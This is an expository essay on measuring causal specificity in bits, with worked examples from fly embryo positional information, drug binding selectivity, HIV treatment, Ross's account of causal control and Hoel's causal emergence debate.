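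If the settings have a standard deviation of 40 units and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the variances are 1,600 and 100, and the information is ½ log2 17, or about 2.04 bits. A noiseless dial with four equally likely positions would provide about the same amount. Halving the noise to 5 units raises the information to 3.01 bits, about as much as a dial with eight such positions would provide.

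Each further bit therefore requires about half the noise. If the noise comes from the random arrival of molecules, halving it requires averaging over four times as many molecules. The result counts as specificity only if someone sets the cause from outside.

### Measuring the gap genes

Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2013), in *Positional information, in bits*, measured the levels of the four gap proteins in 24 embryos. They stained each embryo with antibodies carrying a different fluorescent dye for each protein, then recorded the brightness along the embryo's back. Gap protein levels change with time, so the team used only embryos that were 38 to 48 minutes into the fourteenth round of nuclear division. They analysed the middle 80% of each embryo's length, leaving out the ends, where imaging is harder and other genes are involved.

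At a given location, the standard deviation of a protein's level across embryos was usually less than 10% of the protein's maximum level. The researchers estimated their measurement error at less than about 3%, so most of the variation was real. To calculate the information, they took the entropy of a protein's level over all locations and subtracted its average entropy at a single location. This is the same subtraction as in SPEC, but without an intervention.

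They also calculated how much information would remain if cells could detect only whether each protein was above or below a threshold. They chose the four thresholds that preserved the most information overall.

| Gap protein | Information from the full range of levels | Information from on/off readings |
|---|---|---|
| Hunchback | 2.26 bits | 0.89 bits |
| Krüppel | 1.95 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Giant | 1.84 bits | 0.82 bits |
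| Knirps | 1.75 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Sum of the four | 7.80 bits | 3.17 bits |
| All four together | 4.1 bits | 2.92 bits |

An on/off reading of one gene can give at most 1 bit, so the textbook picture of gap genes as on in some regions and off in others misses much of the information. The four genes together provide 4.1 bits, far less than the sum of their separate figures, because the information they carry partly overlaps. The total therefore cannot be divided among the genes as if their individual scores added up to it.

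### From bits to an error in position

A protein's level is most useful for locating a cell where it changes steeply along the embryo. For a single gene,

error in position = noise in the level / slope of the level.

If the noise is 10% of the maximum level and the level falls by 5% of the maximum for each 1% of the embryo's length, the error in position is 2% of the length. The same noise produces a much larger error where the level is nearly flat. The levels of the four genes change steeply in different places, so together they specify position along the whole axis.

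When several genes have independent noise, their values of 1/error² add up, so two genes that each have an error of 2% would give a combined error of about 1.4%. Dubuis and colleagues used a more general formula because the noise in the gap genes is correlated. For example, where an embryo has slightly too much Hunchback, it tends to have slightly too little Krüppel.

The combined error was close to 1% of the embryo's length almost everywhere. A Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1% leaves as much uncertainty as a uniform distribution over a stretch √(2πe) ≈ 4.13 times as wide, or 4.13% of the embryo's length. The middle 80% of the embryo contains about 19.4 such stretches, which gives log2 19.4 ≈ 4.3 bits. The measured errors were slightly larger than 1% on average and gave 4.14 bits, close to the 4.1 bits from the direct calculation.

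Location here is measured as a fraction of the embryo's length rather than as an absolute distance from one end. *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* supports this choice by showing that the stripes and boundaries of gene activity stay at the same proportional positions in embryos of different lengths.

### Enough to identify every cell?

There are about 58 nuclei in a row along the part of the embryo that Dubuis and colleagues studied. Giving each nucleus a unique identity would take log2 58, or about 5.9 bits, nearly 2 bits more than the gap genes provide. The gap genes fall short even though the 1% error is smaller than the distance between neighbouring nuclei, which is about 1.4%, because the 1% is a standard deviation and some errors are larger. With a standard deviation of 1%, the estimate for a nucleus would be off by at least one place in a given direction about 8% of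 the time.

Some of the missing information may lie in the relations between cells. If errors at neighbouring locations are similar, the position estimates may all be shifted forwards but remain in the right order. Dubuis and colleagues found that the gap genes provide 0.7 bits more about position relative to the overall pattern than about position measured from the front of the embryo. In *Finding the Last Bits of Positional Information*, McGough, Casademunt and colleagues (2024) found that the long-range correlations crucial to supplying the missing information are already present in the gap protein levels.

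To use such correlations, cells would probably have to compare their states with those of other cells. *Nonlocal decoding of positional and correlational information during development* (2025) concludes that how cells are arranged and how they communicate can matter as much as the gradients. The 4.1-bit limit therefore applies to a cell that responds only to its own gap proteins at one moment, not to the whole embryo.

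Dubuis and colleagues also asked how close the embryo comes to the *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can give. They held the measured errors fixed and calculated the information that an ideal spacing of nuclei would give. The embryo reaches 98.4% of that maximum. Because the error is nearly the same everywhere, crowding nuclei into the more precise regions would add little information.

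Another gene network might still do better, since this high score takes the noise and the slopes as given. *From the possible to the optimal* (2026) reports simulations in which a computer adjusted networks of four genes, driven by three noisy maternal inputs, to maximize positional information. The resulting networks averaged about 4.4 bits, compared with the paper's figure of 4.2 bits for the fly, so the embryo has little room for improvement, at least within this model.

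### Do the cells use the bits?

Dubuis and colleagues measured how a cell's location relates to its protein levels. Measuring the proteins' specificity for the cell's fate would require relating those levels to what happens next, which their calculation didn't include. A protein with the same spatial pattern but no effect on anything would have scored just as well. Even the correlation between gap proteins and later stripes could arise because the maternal gradients control both separately.

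An observer with a microscope could also overestimate how much information reaches the next set of genes, because the observer can measure the concentration of a regulatory protein more accurately than the cell can. *Trading bits in the readout from a genetic network* (2020) explains that a cell in effect measures this concentration by the arrival of the protein's molecules at binding sites on the DNA, which is a noisy process because concentrations are low.

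Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal decoding of information from a genetic network*, tested whether the embryo uses the information. They first built a *decoder* from measurements of normal embryos. For any combination x of the four protein levels, it gives the probability of each location by Bayes' rule:

p(location | x) = p(x | location) p(location) / p(x).

In a normal embryo, the most probable location is nearly always close to the true one. The researchers then applied the same decoder to embryos from six kinds of mutant mother. The mutations removed the Bicoid, Nanos or Torso signal, singly or in pairs, which changed the gap protein levels throughout the embryo. If the pair-rule genes respond to these levels as the decoder does, a stripe should appear wherever mutant cells have the levels normally found at a stripe.

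In embryos without Bicoid, for example, the levels 55% of the way along the embryo resembled those at 67% in a normal embryo, where there is a stripe of the pair-rule gene *even-skipped*. The decoder therefore predicted a stripe at 55%, and the embryos had one there. The levels at 23% resembled those normally found at 75%, so the decoder predicted a second copy of the seventh stripe near the front, which the embryos also had.

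Across three pair-rule genes and all six mutants, the decoder correctly predicted that 57 sharp stripes would appear, and nearly all the predicted positions matched the actual ones to within the variation between embryos. It also predicted nine diffuse bands. It missed three stripes and predicted two that didn't appear. This is a strong result because the researchers had not adjusted the decoder to fit the mutants.

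One of the failures occurred where the mutant's combination of protein levels was outside the range sampled in normal embryos. Observations of normal embryos can't show how cells would respond to combinations that never occur in them. Specificity measured over all the levels an experimenter could impose might therefore differ from any measurement based on normal variation.

The experiment also provides evidence for graded control rather than a set of switches. When the researchers treated each gap gene as either on or off, the decoder gave ambiguous locations even in normal embryos. In embryos without the Torso signal, differences of only 10–20% in gap protein levels accounted for measurable shifts of the stripes.

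The mutations are still not quite an intervention on the gap proteins, because they act on the maternal signals, which might also affect the stripes by another route. But if such a route had a large influence, a decoder that used only gap protein levels should have failed when the signals were missing. The researchers also measured gap proteins and stripes in different embryos, so they could show that the two patterns matched on average and varied to a similar extent, but not that an error in one embryo's gap proteins shifted that embryo's stripes.

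### Setting the gradients by hand

Experiments that change the dose of a morphogen come closer to fine-grained control. In 1988 Wolfgang Driever and Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard showed that raising the level of Bicoid moves structures in the front half of the embryo backwards, and lowering it moves them forwards. Wieschaus went further by flattening all three maternal gradients and setting them to different uniform levels. The cells along the trunk of each embryo then all had the same pattern of gene activity, which matched the pattern at one location in a normal embryo.

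| Maternal Hunchback | Capicua | Characteristic proteins | Matching location, from the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Krüppel | 53% |
| Low | High | Knirps | 62% |
| None | High | Giant | 69% |
| High | 15% of normal | Hunchback and Brachyenteron | 85% |

If we treat these interventions as four equally likely settings that each reliably produce a different pattern, they have 2 bits of specificity for the pattern. That figure depends on how many settings Wieschaus tried, and finer steps might reveal more specificity. Positional information in the same embryos is zero, because the protein levels are the same all along the axis. Flattening a gradient removes the information about location, but the interventions can still have specificity because the cells can still respond to the morphogen's level.

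Wieschaus also restored one gradient at a time. Bicoid can affect the abdomen as well as the head and thorax, which are missing from an embryo whose mother lacks *bicoid*. When Bicoid was the only gradient, the parts that formed depended on the uniform level of maternal Hunchback. With high Hunchback, the embryo formed a head and a thorax, sometimes followed by a small, unsegmented patch of abdomen. With low Hunchback, it also formed five normal abdominal segments, and with none it formed six.

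So Bicoid can control much more of the pattern than its removal suggests. Removing a cause shows only the effects that other causes can't make up for, so it underestimates any cause whose effects overlap with theirs. The experiment is also a biological example for Calcott's hierarchical analysis, since the level of Hunchback determines how much of the pattern the Bicoid gradient can control.

Precision depends on the other gradients too. In the front part of Bicoid-only embryos, the error in boundary position was 1.8% of the embryo's length, compared with 1.2% in normal embryos. If the errors are Gaussian, this is a loss of log2(1.8/1.2), or about 0.6 bits. At the rearmost boundary Wieschaus examined, the error was 4%, mainly because the protein level changed less steeply there. Wieschaus cautions that the experiment wasn't designed for a detailed analysis of precision, so these figures are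 approximate.

### What biologists use the number for

In *Positional Information and the Measurement of Specificity* (2020), the philosopher Alan Love uses the fly measurements to compare biologists' practice with the debate over causal parity. He argues that biologists who measure positional information want to know whether the specificity they have measured explains the phenomenon they are studying, not whether genes contain more positional information than other factors do.

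The paper by Dubuis and colleagues fits this description well. They compare the 4.1 bits with what the embryo needs, not with a score for a rival cause. The stripes form in the same place to within about 1% of the embryo's length, and the gap proteins specify location about as precisely. The proteins could therefore account for the precision of the stripes without any later correction. Ranking the causes couldn't have shown this, because even the most specific cause may not be specific enough to place the stripes so precisely.

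As with *Dscam*, the DNA sequence would score 0 bits here, because all the nuclei share it. The choice of probabilities, a major difficulty in that dispute, is easier here because the nuclei are almost evenly spaced, so counting each one once gives a natural distribution over locations.

Biologists do compare causes in this research. Dubuis and colleagues compare single gap genes with all four, and Wieschaus compares the three maternal gradients. These comparisons are consistent with Love's claim because they concern how the parts of one system produce the pattern, not whether genes deserve special status. But a description of what biologists measure can't show that philosophers are wrong to ask the broader question.

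Love's phrase "measured causal specificity" also needs qualifying, because the 2013 measurement established only how much information was available. The evidence that cells respond to it came from the experiments on mutants. As Petkova and colleagues write, "showing that precise information is available is not enough".

We also can't tell from the number of bits how the pattern forms, because the same 4.1 bits could arise if each cell responded separately to Bicoid or if the cells produced the pattern by signalling to one another. Jaeger and Verd (2020), in *Dynamic positional information*, therefore recommend using information theory to study decoding and the spread of errors, and a second notion of positional information to assess the output of pattern-forming mechanisms.

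## Drugs and laboratory tools that work best as switches

A geneticist who wants to know whether mice need a certain gene will often disable it completely. A doctor treating HIV wants to stop the virus from multiplying altogether. Neither has much use for fine-grained control, yet interventionists prefer causes that provide it. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* explains that they do so because such causes offer many ways to control an effect, while a switch offers only two. This reason doesn't account for how reliable each setting is or what else it affects.

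### Switching off a gene

Janella Baxter, who wrote that paper, also defended switch-like control in a talk at the Philosophy of Science Association's symposium *Causal and Informational Specificity in Biological Practice* (2018). A later chapter by Baxter, which *Causal selection in context* summarises, argues from two kinds of genetic experiment. In tissues and whole organisms, a trait often depends on how much of a gene's product the cells make, rather than on the gene's exact sequence. A gene *knockdown* reduces that amount to a degree the experimenter can adjust. A gene *knockout* stops the gene's expression entirely, so it works like a switch. Both are prominent in genetic research, although the knockout has no fine-grained specificity.

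One reason to choose the knockout is that a knockdown that leaves the trait unchanged is hard to interpret. The gene may be irrelevant, or the remaining product may be enough.

Another reason is that, as Baxter points out, the amount of product may have a threshold effect. Suppose an experimenter can use a knockdown to set a protein to eight levels, from none to the normal amount, and the trait disappears only when there is none. If all eight levels are equally likely, the protein level has 0.54 bits of specificity for the trait, because seven of the levels have the same effect. A knockout performed on half of the animals has 1 bit. The knockdown gives finer control over the protein, with 3 bits of specificity, but it is less specific for the trait than the knockout.

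An experimenter could also get the full bit from the eight-level dial by using only its lowest and highest settings. A dial that reliably reaches both extremes can do anything a switch can, so preferring the switch requires a further reason. For example, the settings in between might be dangerous, or the dial might fail to reach "off" or disturb other things along the way.

Baxter's 2019 paper is about technology that gives finer control. Its main example is a tool from Peter Schultz's laboratory that resembles the tRNA exchanges Weber excluded as biologically abnormal. The researchers gave bacteria an extra tRNA and an enzyme that loads it with an amino acid not normally found in proteins. The tRNA reads a codon that usually ends a protein, so the ribosome adds the new amino acid there instead of stopping. Chemists can choose among many amino acids by modifying the enzyme.

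The tool works because the new pair is *orthogonal* to the cell's own machinery, meaning that the cell's enzymes don't load the new tRNA and the new enzyme doesn't load the cell's tRNAs. Otherwise the unusual amino acid would end up throughout the cell's proteins, and the cell would probably die, as in Weber's objection to wholesale tRNA exchanges. So even this dial must have few other effects to work.

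### Binding one target and few others

Drug designers call this kind of selectivity "specificity", a term that can be confused with fine control. The idea goes back to Paul Ehrlich, who noticed in the 1870s that certain dyes stained only particular parts of a cell. He later hoped for a "magic bullet", a drug that would attack a disease and leave the rest of the body alone.

Lean (2020) argues in *Binding Specificity and Causal Selection in Drug Design* that a drug's *binding specificity*, its tendency to bind its target rather than other molecules, is not fine-grained control. Many switch-like processes in cells depend on highly specific binding, but a process with only two states has very little fine-grained specificity, however selective the molecules that operate it are.

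The chemistry makes the difference easy to calculate. *Affinity* is the strength with which a drug binds a protein. Chemists express it as the dissociation constant, K_D, which is the concentration of drug at which half of the protein is bound. A low K_D means a high affinity. If the drug is plentiful and its concentration is L, then

fraction of protein bound = L / (L + K_D).

Lean analyzes binding specificity as a drug's affinity for its target *relative* to its affinity for "decoys", the proteins it should not bind. Two drugs can have the same K_D for their target but differ in specificity. A decoy's K_D might be 1,000 times higher than the target's for the selective drug, but only 10 times higher for the unselective one.

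| Concentration, in multiples of the target's K_D | Target bound, either drug | Decoy bound, selective drug | Decoy bound, unselective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% | 91% |

The two drugs have the same effect on the target at every concentration, so they have the same SPEC. They differ only in their effect on the decoy.

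A drug becomes less selective at the doses needed to make it a dependable off switch. At a concentration equal to K_D, the selective drug binds 500 times as large a share of the target as of the decoy. At 100 times K_D, where it shuts the target down almost completely, the ratio is only 11. Decoys can also soak up the drug, as Lean notes, so an unselective drug may need a higher dose.

Woodward treated the selectivity of enzymes as a case of his other sense of specificity, in which one cause has one effect. Lean agrees, with two amendments. First, no drug binds only its target, so the one-to-one relation is an ideal that drugs approach to varying degrees. Second, a drug can be highly specific even if other drugs bind the same target, so the cause should have one effect, but that effect may have several causes.

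The two senses of specificity are still connected, as Woodward observed, because a collection of selective causes can provide fine control. Ten drugs that each reliably shut down a different protein can be given in 1,024 combinations, each producing a different state of the ten proteins. If all combinations are equally likely, the drugs have 10 bits of specificity for that state. If each drug also shut down some of the other targets, many of those states would be impossible to produce.

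Selective drugs help researchers find causes as well as use them. Lean quotes the chemist Bruce Eaton and colleagues, who point out that many ideas about which protein to target will be wrong. To test such an idea, researchers need a compound that blocks only that protein, because if it blocks several, they can't tell which one made the difference. Lean therefore suggests that a specific drug approximates an ideal intervention, one that changes its target without affecting anything else in the system. SPEC assumes such interventions, so an unselective drug is poorly suited even to measuring how much control its target has over a disease.

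### Stopping a virus that mutates

In HIV treatment, intermediate settings can be harmful. New virus particles depend on the viral protease, an enzyme that cuts long protein chains into working parts. A drug that blocks the protease stops the particles from infecting more cells. But if the drug blocks only some of the protease, the virus keeps multiplying and, because HIV makes many errors in copying its genes, producing mutants. Mutants whose protease the drug binds less well have an advantage and can become the most common.

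The doctor wants the drug to prevent multiplication no matter how much of it the patient absorbs. Halving the concentration lowers the share of the target that is bound from 99% to 98% if the concentration starts at 100 times K_D, but from 50% to 33% if it starts at K_D. The higher range is better for treatment because changes in the dose make so little difference there.

A drug that fits one form of a viral protein very exactly may fail when the protein mutates. For rapidly mutating viruses, Lean says, designers may want *broad specificity*, where the drug binds a range of variants while still avoiding decoys. This makes the drug's effect more stable in Woodward's sense, because it persists when the virus changes.

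Neal (2019), in *When Causal Specificity Does Not Matter (Much)*, applies Woodward's analysis to HIV treatment and argues that less causally specific drugs produce better outcomes and that researchers value them more highly. If so, the importance of a cause depends on the goals of the people using it, rather than generally increasing with its specificity, as many philosophers of biology have assumed.

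A drug can be unselective among variants of a viral protein and still highly selective between viral and human proteins, so Neal's conclusion is compatible with the high value that drug designers place on binding specificity. Lean proposes treating all the desirable targets as one variable and all the decoys as another, then comparing the drug's effects on the two groups. Which proteins belong in which group depends on what the drug is for, so binding strengths alone can't determine broad specificity. Lean compares the distinction between targets and decoys to the one between garden plants and weeds.

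### Three properties that can come apart

People who want control may want many settings, a reliable result from each setting, or few effects on other things. Each of the hypothetical drugs below has only two of these three properties. They all act on the same target enzyme, and each drug's doses are equally likely.

| Drug | Doses | SPEC for the target | Uncertainty left about the target | SPEC for a second enzyme |
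|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective switch | 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Noisy dial | 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unselective dial | 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The selective switch turns the target fully on or off. The noisy dial can produce sixteen levels of activity, but each dose produces one of two neighbouring levels at random. The unselective dial sets the target's activity exactly, but it also sets a second enzyme to one of eight levels.

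The switch has a lower SPEC for the target than the two dials, which tie, but it is the best of the three for finding out whether the target causes a disease. This is because the unselective dial always changes two enzymes at once, and the noisy dial sometimes leaves the target slightly active even at its lowest setting. In Calcott's terms, the noisy dial lacks precision.

The switch would be useless to someone who needed to hold the enzyme at a third of its normal activity. Many treatments need this kind of fine control. For example, people with phenylketonuria must limit how much phenylalanine they eat, but they can't cut it out entirely, because the body needs some to make proteins.

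Lower values are better in the table's last column, since any control over the second enzyme is unwanted. But the number of bits is a poor guide to harm. A drug that stops the heart at one of its two doses has at most 1 bit of specificity for that effect, while a drug that turns urine one of eight harmless shades of yellow, depending on the dose, could have 3 bits.

### Ross on choosing causes for control

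If the best kind of control depends on the purpose, the choice of which causes to cite in an explanation may too. Ross (2019) develops this idea for diseases in *Causal Control*. Doctors agree that a virus is the cause of seasonal flu, although lack of sleep also makes infection more likely. Ross argues that such choices follow from the aim of preventing and curing disease, whereas Mill thought them capricious.

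On this account, selecting a cause takes three steps. The first is to fix the contrast that needs explaining, which for a disease is usually having it versus not having it. The second is to keep only factors that can change a living patient from one state to the other. Oxygen fails this test for scurvy because removing it kills the patient without curing the disease. The third is to compare the kinds of control the remaining factors offer. Ross looks for control that is specific, probable and stable.

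"Specific" here means that the same factors cause all or most cases of the disease, so acting on them helps most patients. Ross notes that this differs from the fine-grained sense.

*Probable* control means reliable control. Ross compares a light switch that produces the expected result 99% of the time with one that does so only 60% of the time. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the first has 0.92 bits of specificity for the light and the second only 0.03, so SPEC measures this kind of control well. Vitamin C has *stable* control over scurvy, in Woodward's sense, because it prevents the disease in people with different genes and in different climates.

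The list doesn't include fine-grained control. Ross counts it as "an added advantage" if a cause also explains how severe a disease is. A cause that explained only severity, and not why some people don't have the disease, would be unsatisfying.

This helps with Farrell's example of phenylketonuria, where diet controls severity more finely than the gene does. Ross's target is the presence of the disease, which requires both the gene variant and the diet. If each is independently present half of the time, either one alone has 0.31 bits of specificity for the disease. Together they have 0.81 bits, which is all the uncertainty about whether the disease is present. Ross therefore says that doctors explain the disease by citing both, whereas Farrell says that they select the gene. They disagree about medical practice, which a measure of specificity can't settle.

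In a later chapter, *Causal Explanation in Biology*, Ross extends the account beyond disease and lists speed, strength and stability as ideals of control. Strength is close to what Ross had called probable control. Speed matters because a cause may act too slowly to be useful. Without enzymes, some reactions in the body would take years or decades. Ross also values knowledge of the steps between a cause and its effect, because each is another place to intervene. In some bacteria, for example, lactose switches on a set of genes by removing a protein that keeps RNA polymerase away from them. Someone who knows this can act on the blocking protein or the polymerase as well as on the lactose.

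### How far this reconciles the cases

Ross's approach fits easily with that of Woodward, who also valued specificity, stability and proportionality partly because they are useful for control. On this view, preferring the HIV drug that works against more mutants means preferring stability to one kind of specificity. That preference conflicts with Woodward's view only if fine-grained or one-to-one causes are supposed to be better for every purpose.

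Waters's claim about DNA also holds in a limited form. Explaining why RNA molecules have many different sequences requires a cause with many different values, and a switch has too few. According to *Causal selection in context*, Waters has since acknowledged that explanations based on specificity are confined to effects close to DNA within the cell. Waters also hoped that specificity would explain why biologists focus on genes. It explains this less well, because biologists often study genes by knocking them out, which uses them as switches.

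Ross's account has two weaknesses as a general rule for choosing causes. First, it doesn't determine how to weigh one kind of control against another. A fast but unreliable cause and a slow but reliable one might both qualify, and Ross allows that the list of ideals is incomplete and that priorities vary between fields. Second, with enough ideals to choose from, one could justify almost any selection after the fact, unless the purpose is clear beforehand. Farrell argues that scientists' aims depend on their existing tools, which makes it harder to guarantee that the purpose is clear beforehand.

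The other weakness is that researchers sometimes redefine a disease to suit its causes. Different cases of Parkinson's disease seem to have different combinations of causes, and Ross reports that some researchers therefore propose dividing it into several diseases. Each new disease would then have a specific cause partly because of how they had defined it. Ross acknowledges this back-and-forth between identifying causes and defining diseases. Redefining a disease this way can still be good medicine, since patients whose illness has the same cause are more likely to benefit from the same treatment.

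Fine-grained control is one of several desirable properties of a cause, and SPEC for a single effect covers only some of them. Assessing side effects means measuring SPEC separately for each one, and assessing stability means repeating the measurement under different background conditions. Accounting for speed means specifying when to measure the effect, because a slow-acting cause may have no specificity for a patient's condition tomorrow but a great deal for it next year.

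## One system described finely and coarsely

In the eight-level knockdown example, the protein level had 0.54 bits of specificity for the trait, and a knockout had 1 bit. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gets almost the same two figures from a single system by describing it first with eight states and then with two. Hoel concludes that a coarse description can capture more causation than a complete one, which would mean that specificity depends on how we describe a system as well as on how it works. But the specificity rises only because the probabilities of the interventions change along with the description. If those probabilities are held fixed, the specificity stays the same, and the coarse description's only advantage is that it makes fewer irrelevant distinctions.

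### Effective information

Hoel's measure is *effective information*, which *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst 2020) traces to a 2003 paper by Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns. To measure how strongly one part of a system, such as a group of neurons, affects another, they replaced the first part's outputs with random noise, so that all outputs were equally likely, and calculated the mutual information between the two parts. This is SPEC with equal probabilities for all states of the cause.

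Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, applies the measure to whole systems that change step by step. The cause is the state to which an experimenter sets the system, and the effect is the system's state one step later. *Determinism* is high if each state leads reliably to one next state. *Degeneracy* is high if different states tend to lead to the same next states. For a system with n states, Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, define them as

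determinism = 1 − H(E|do(C)) / log2 n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log2 n.

Subtracting degeneracy from determinism and multiplying by log2 n gives H(E) − H(E|do(C)), which is the effective information.

Hoel compares a light switch with a 256-position dimmer, each controlling its own bulb perfectly. Both have a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 0, but the switch has 1 bit of effective information and the dimmer has 8. The formula for effective information thus has separate terms that roughly match Ferreira Ruiz's two components, with log2 n for repertoire and determinism minus degeneracy for connectedness.

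### Eight states or two

Hoel's simplest example is a system with eight states. The system moves at random among the first seven, sometimes staying in the same one. If it is in the eighth, it always stays there.

Suppose an experimenter sets the system to each state with a probability of 1/8. All eight states are then equally likely one step later, so H(E) is 3 bits. Setting the system to the eighth state leaves no uncertainty about the next state, while setting it to any other leaves log2 7, or about 2.81 bits. The average is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the effective information is 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits. (Hoel gives 0.55.)

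We can group the first seven states as "moving" and call the eighth "fixed". Each of these coarse states always leads to itself, so if the two are equally likely, the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls this kind of gain *causal emergence*.

But equal probabilities for the two coarse states mean unequal probabilities for the eight fine ones. Hoel defines setting a system to a coarse state as setting it to one of the corresponding fine states at random. Each of the first seven states therefore has a probability of 1/14, and the eighth has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/8. With these probabilities, the fine description also gives 1 bit.

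| Description | Probability of the eighth state | H(E) | H(E\|do(C)) | SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states | 1/8 | 3 bits | 2.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Two states | 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Eight states | 1/2 | 2.40 bits | 1.40 bits | 1 bit |
| Two states | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the first row with the last. In every row, SPEC equals the uncertainty about whether the experimenter has chosen the eighth state, because the choice among the other seven makes no difference to what happens next. The mismatch in probabilities grows with the number of jumping states. With 999 jumping states and one fixed state, equal probabilities give 0.011 bits for the fine description but still 1 bit for the coarse one.

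In any system, grouping states never increases the number of bits as long as the probabilities match, because anyone who knows the fine state also knows which group it belongs to.

### Hoel's defence

Hoel attributes the gain to the change in probabilities, and says that the choice of model can "warp" them. Lumping states together is one way to do this, and leaving states out is another. In another of Hoel's examples, six of eight states lead to any state at random, and each of the other two always leads to itself. The full model gives 0.63 bits, and a model without the six random states gives 1 bit.

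Hoel compares coarse descriptions to the codes engineers use to send messages over a noisy line, where using fewer signals can work better if the receiver can reliably tell them apart. This is good advice about which interventions to make, but someone with the fine description can also follow it, as the experimenter with the eight-level knockdown could.

Hoel also defends equal probabilities by comparing them to randomization in a trial. With equal probabilities, the score depends on what each state leads to, not on how often it occurs. That is a good reason to ignore natural frequencies, but not a reason to prefer one grain over another. In a randomized trial, an experimenter could randomize among eight states or between two groups of them.

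Hoel also argues that nature can act on a system much as an experimenter does, with probabilities that may suit a coarse description. If natural influences put the eight-state system in its eighth state half the time, 1 bit is the right figure, but it is right for the fine description as well as the coarse one.

### The critics

Dewhurst argues that only our description of the system changes in Hoel's examples. Every intervention on a coarse state is also an intervention on some fine state, so the coarse level has no extra causal power. Dewhurst still finds the measure useful for identifying systems that are easier to predict and control under a coarse description.

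Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's coarse interventions can be ambiguous. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* illustrates the problem with total cholesterol. A medium level can consist of low HDL and high LDL, or of medium amounts of both. HDL lowers the risk of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of giving a patient "medium cholesterol" depends on which combination the patient gets.

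A variant of the eight-state system has the same problem. Suppose the first six states jump at random among themselves, and the eighth stays put as before. The seventh leads to the eighth half of the time and to one of the first six otherwise. With equal probabilities over the states at each level, Hoel's measure is 0.57 bits for the fine description and 0.81 for the two-state description, so it still favours lumping the first seven states together. But the effect of setting the system to "moving" now depends on which of the seven states the experimenter picks. The chance of going directly to the eighth state is zero from the first six and one half from the seventh. The coarse description gives only the average, about 7%.

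Eberhardt and Lee's other objection is that lumping states together and skipping time steps can give different results depending on the order. In the variant, a system that starts in a random one of the first seven states has a 7% chance of being in the eighth after two steps. The chance doesn't grow after the first step, because no state leads back to the seventh. Lumping the states first and then applying the coarse description twice gives 14%.

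They trace these problems to Hoel's averaging and to the equal probabilities, which come from outside the system. In a published report on their paper, one reviewer agreed that the equal probabilities were arbitrary but was less worried about ambiguity, since lumping together states with opposite effects should lower the score. In the variant, lumping does lower the score, from 1 bit to 0.81, but not enough for the fine description to score higher. The reviewer also credited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with pointing out earlier that Hoel's fine and coarse interventions don't match. Aaronson had criticized the theory in a blog post, and Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that the criticism seemed to rest on a misunderstanding.

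### A revised theory

Comolatti and Hoel tested whether causal emergence was a quirk of effective information. They examined more than a dozen measures of causal strength from several fields. For each measure, they found cases in which the coarse description scored higher than the fine one.

Many of these measures depend on *sufficiency*, the probability that a cause produces its effect. In the original eight-state system, the first state has a 1/7 chance of leading to the second, whereas in the coarse description, moving is certain to lead to moving. This increase in sufficiency doesn't depend on the probabilities of the interventions, but it compares the probabilities of different effects. Setting the original system to its first state also makes it certain that the next state will be one of the first seven.

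Hoel's latest version of the theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), accepts that causal emergence should not depend on equal probabilities. It still recommends them, but it reports gains even when both descriptions use the observed probabilities. These gains are in "causal primitives" rather than in the number of bits. In Comolatti and Hoel's work, the primitives include determinism and degeneracy.

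The eight-state system shows how such a gain is possible. If the eighth state has a probability of 1/8 in both descriptions, determinism minus degeneracy is 0.18 for the fine one and 0.54 for the coarse one. SPEC is 0.54 bits in both cases, but it is divided by log2 8 = 3 for the fine description and by log2 2 = 1 for the coarse one. The coarse description therefore conveys the same information with fewer distinctions. This is an advantage, but it is closer to what Woodward calls proportionality than to greater control.

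### Measuring proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo's standard example of proportionality is a pigeon trained to peck at red objects. When it pecks at a scarlet object, we could cite either the object's scarlet color or its redness as the cause. "Scarlet" includes an irrelevant detail, since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

*Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) proposes measuring proportionality as SPEC divided by the joint entropy of cause and effect. Calcott and Bourrat discussed the same ratio as a measure of one-to-one specificity. Irrelevant details, such as the shade of red, lower the ratio.

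Suppose the pigeon sees one of four equally likely shades, two red and two blue. A second pigeon has learned to peck a different key for each shade.

| Cause | Effect | SPEC | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shade | Pecks or not | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Red or blue | Pecks or not | 1 bit | 1 |
| Exact shade | Which of four keys | 2 bits | 1 |
| Red or blue | Which of four keys | 1 bit | 0.5 |

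Each description of the cause, coarse or fine, fits the effect described at the same level. So, as Gebharter and Eronen emphasize, it is an empirical question which level is more proportional. In Hoel's eight-state system, with the probability of the eighth state kept at 1/8 throughout, lumping the first seven states together in both cause and effect raises proportionality from 0.10 to 1 and leaves SPEC unchanged.

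Some philosophers argue that mental states have causal powers of their own, on the grounds that a mental state can be more proportional to its effects than the brain state that realizes it. Gebharter and Eronen reply that a more proportional cause can give less control. One of their examples amounts to four equally likely brain states that lead to some further mental state with probabilities of 50%, 80%, 20% and 20%. The first two realize one mental state and the last two realize another, so the two mental states lead to the effect with probabilities of 65% and 20%. The mental cause is slightly more proportional than the neural one (0.085 against 0.069), but it has less specificity for the effect (0.156 bits against 0.192) because the mental description leaves out the difference between 50% and 80%.

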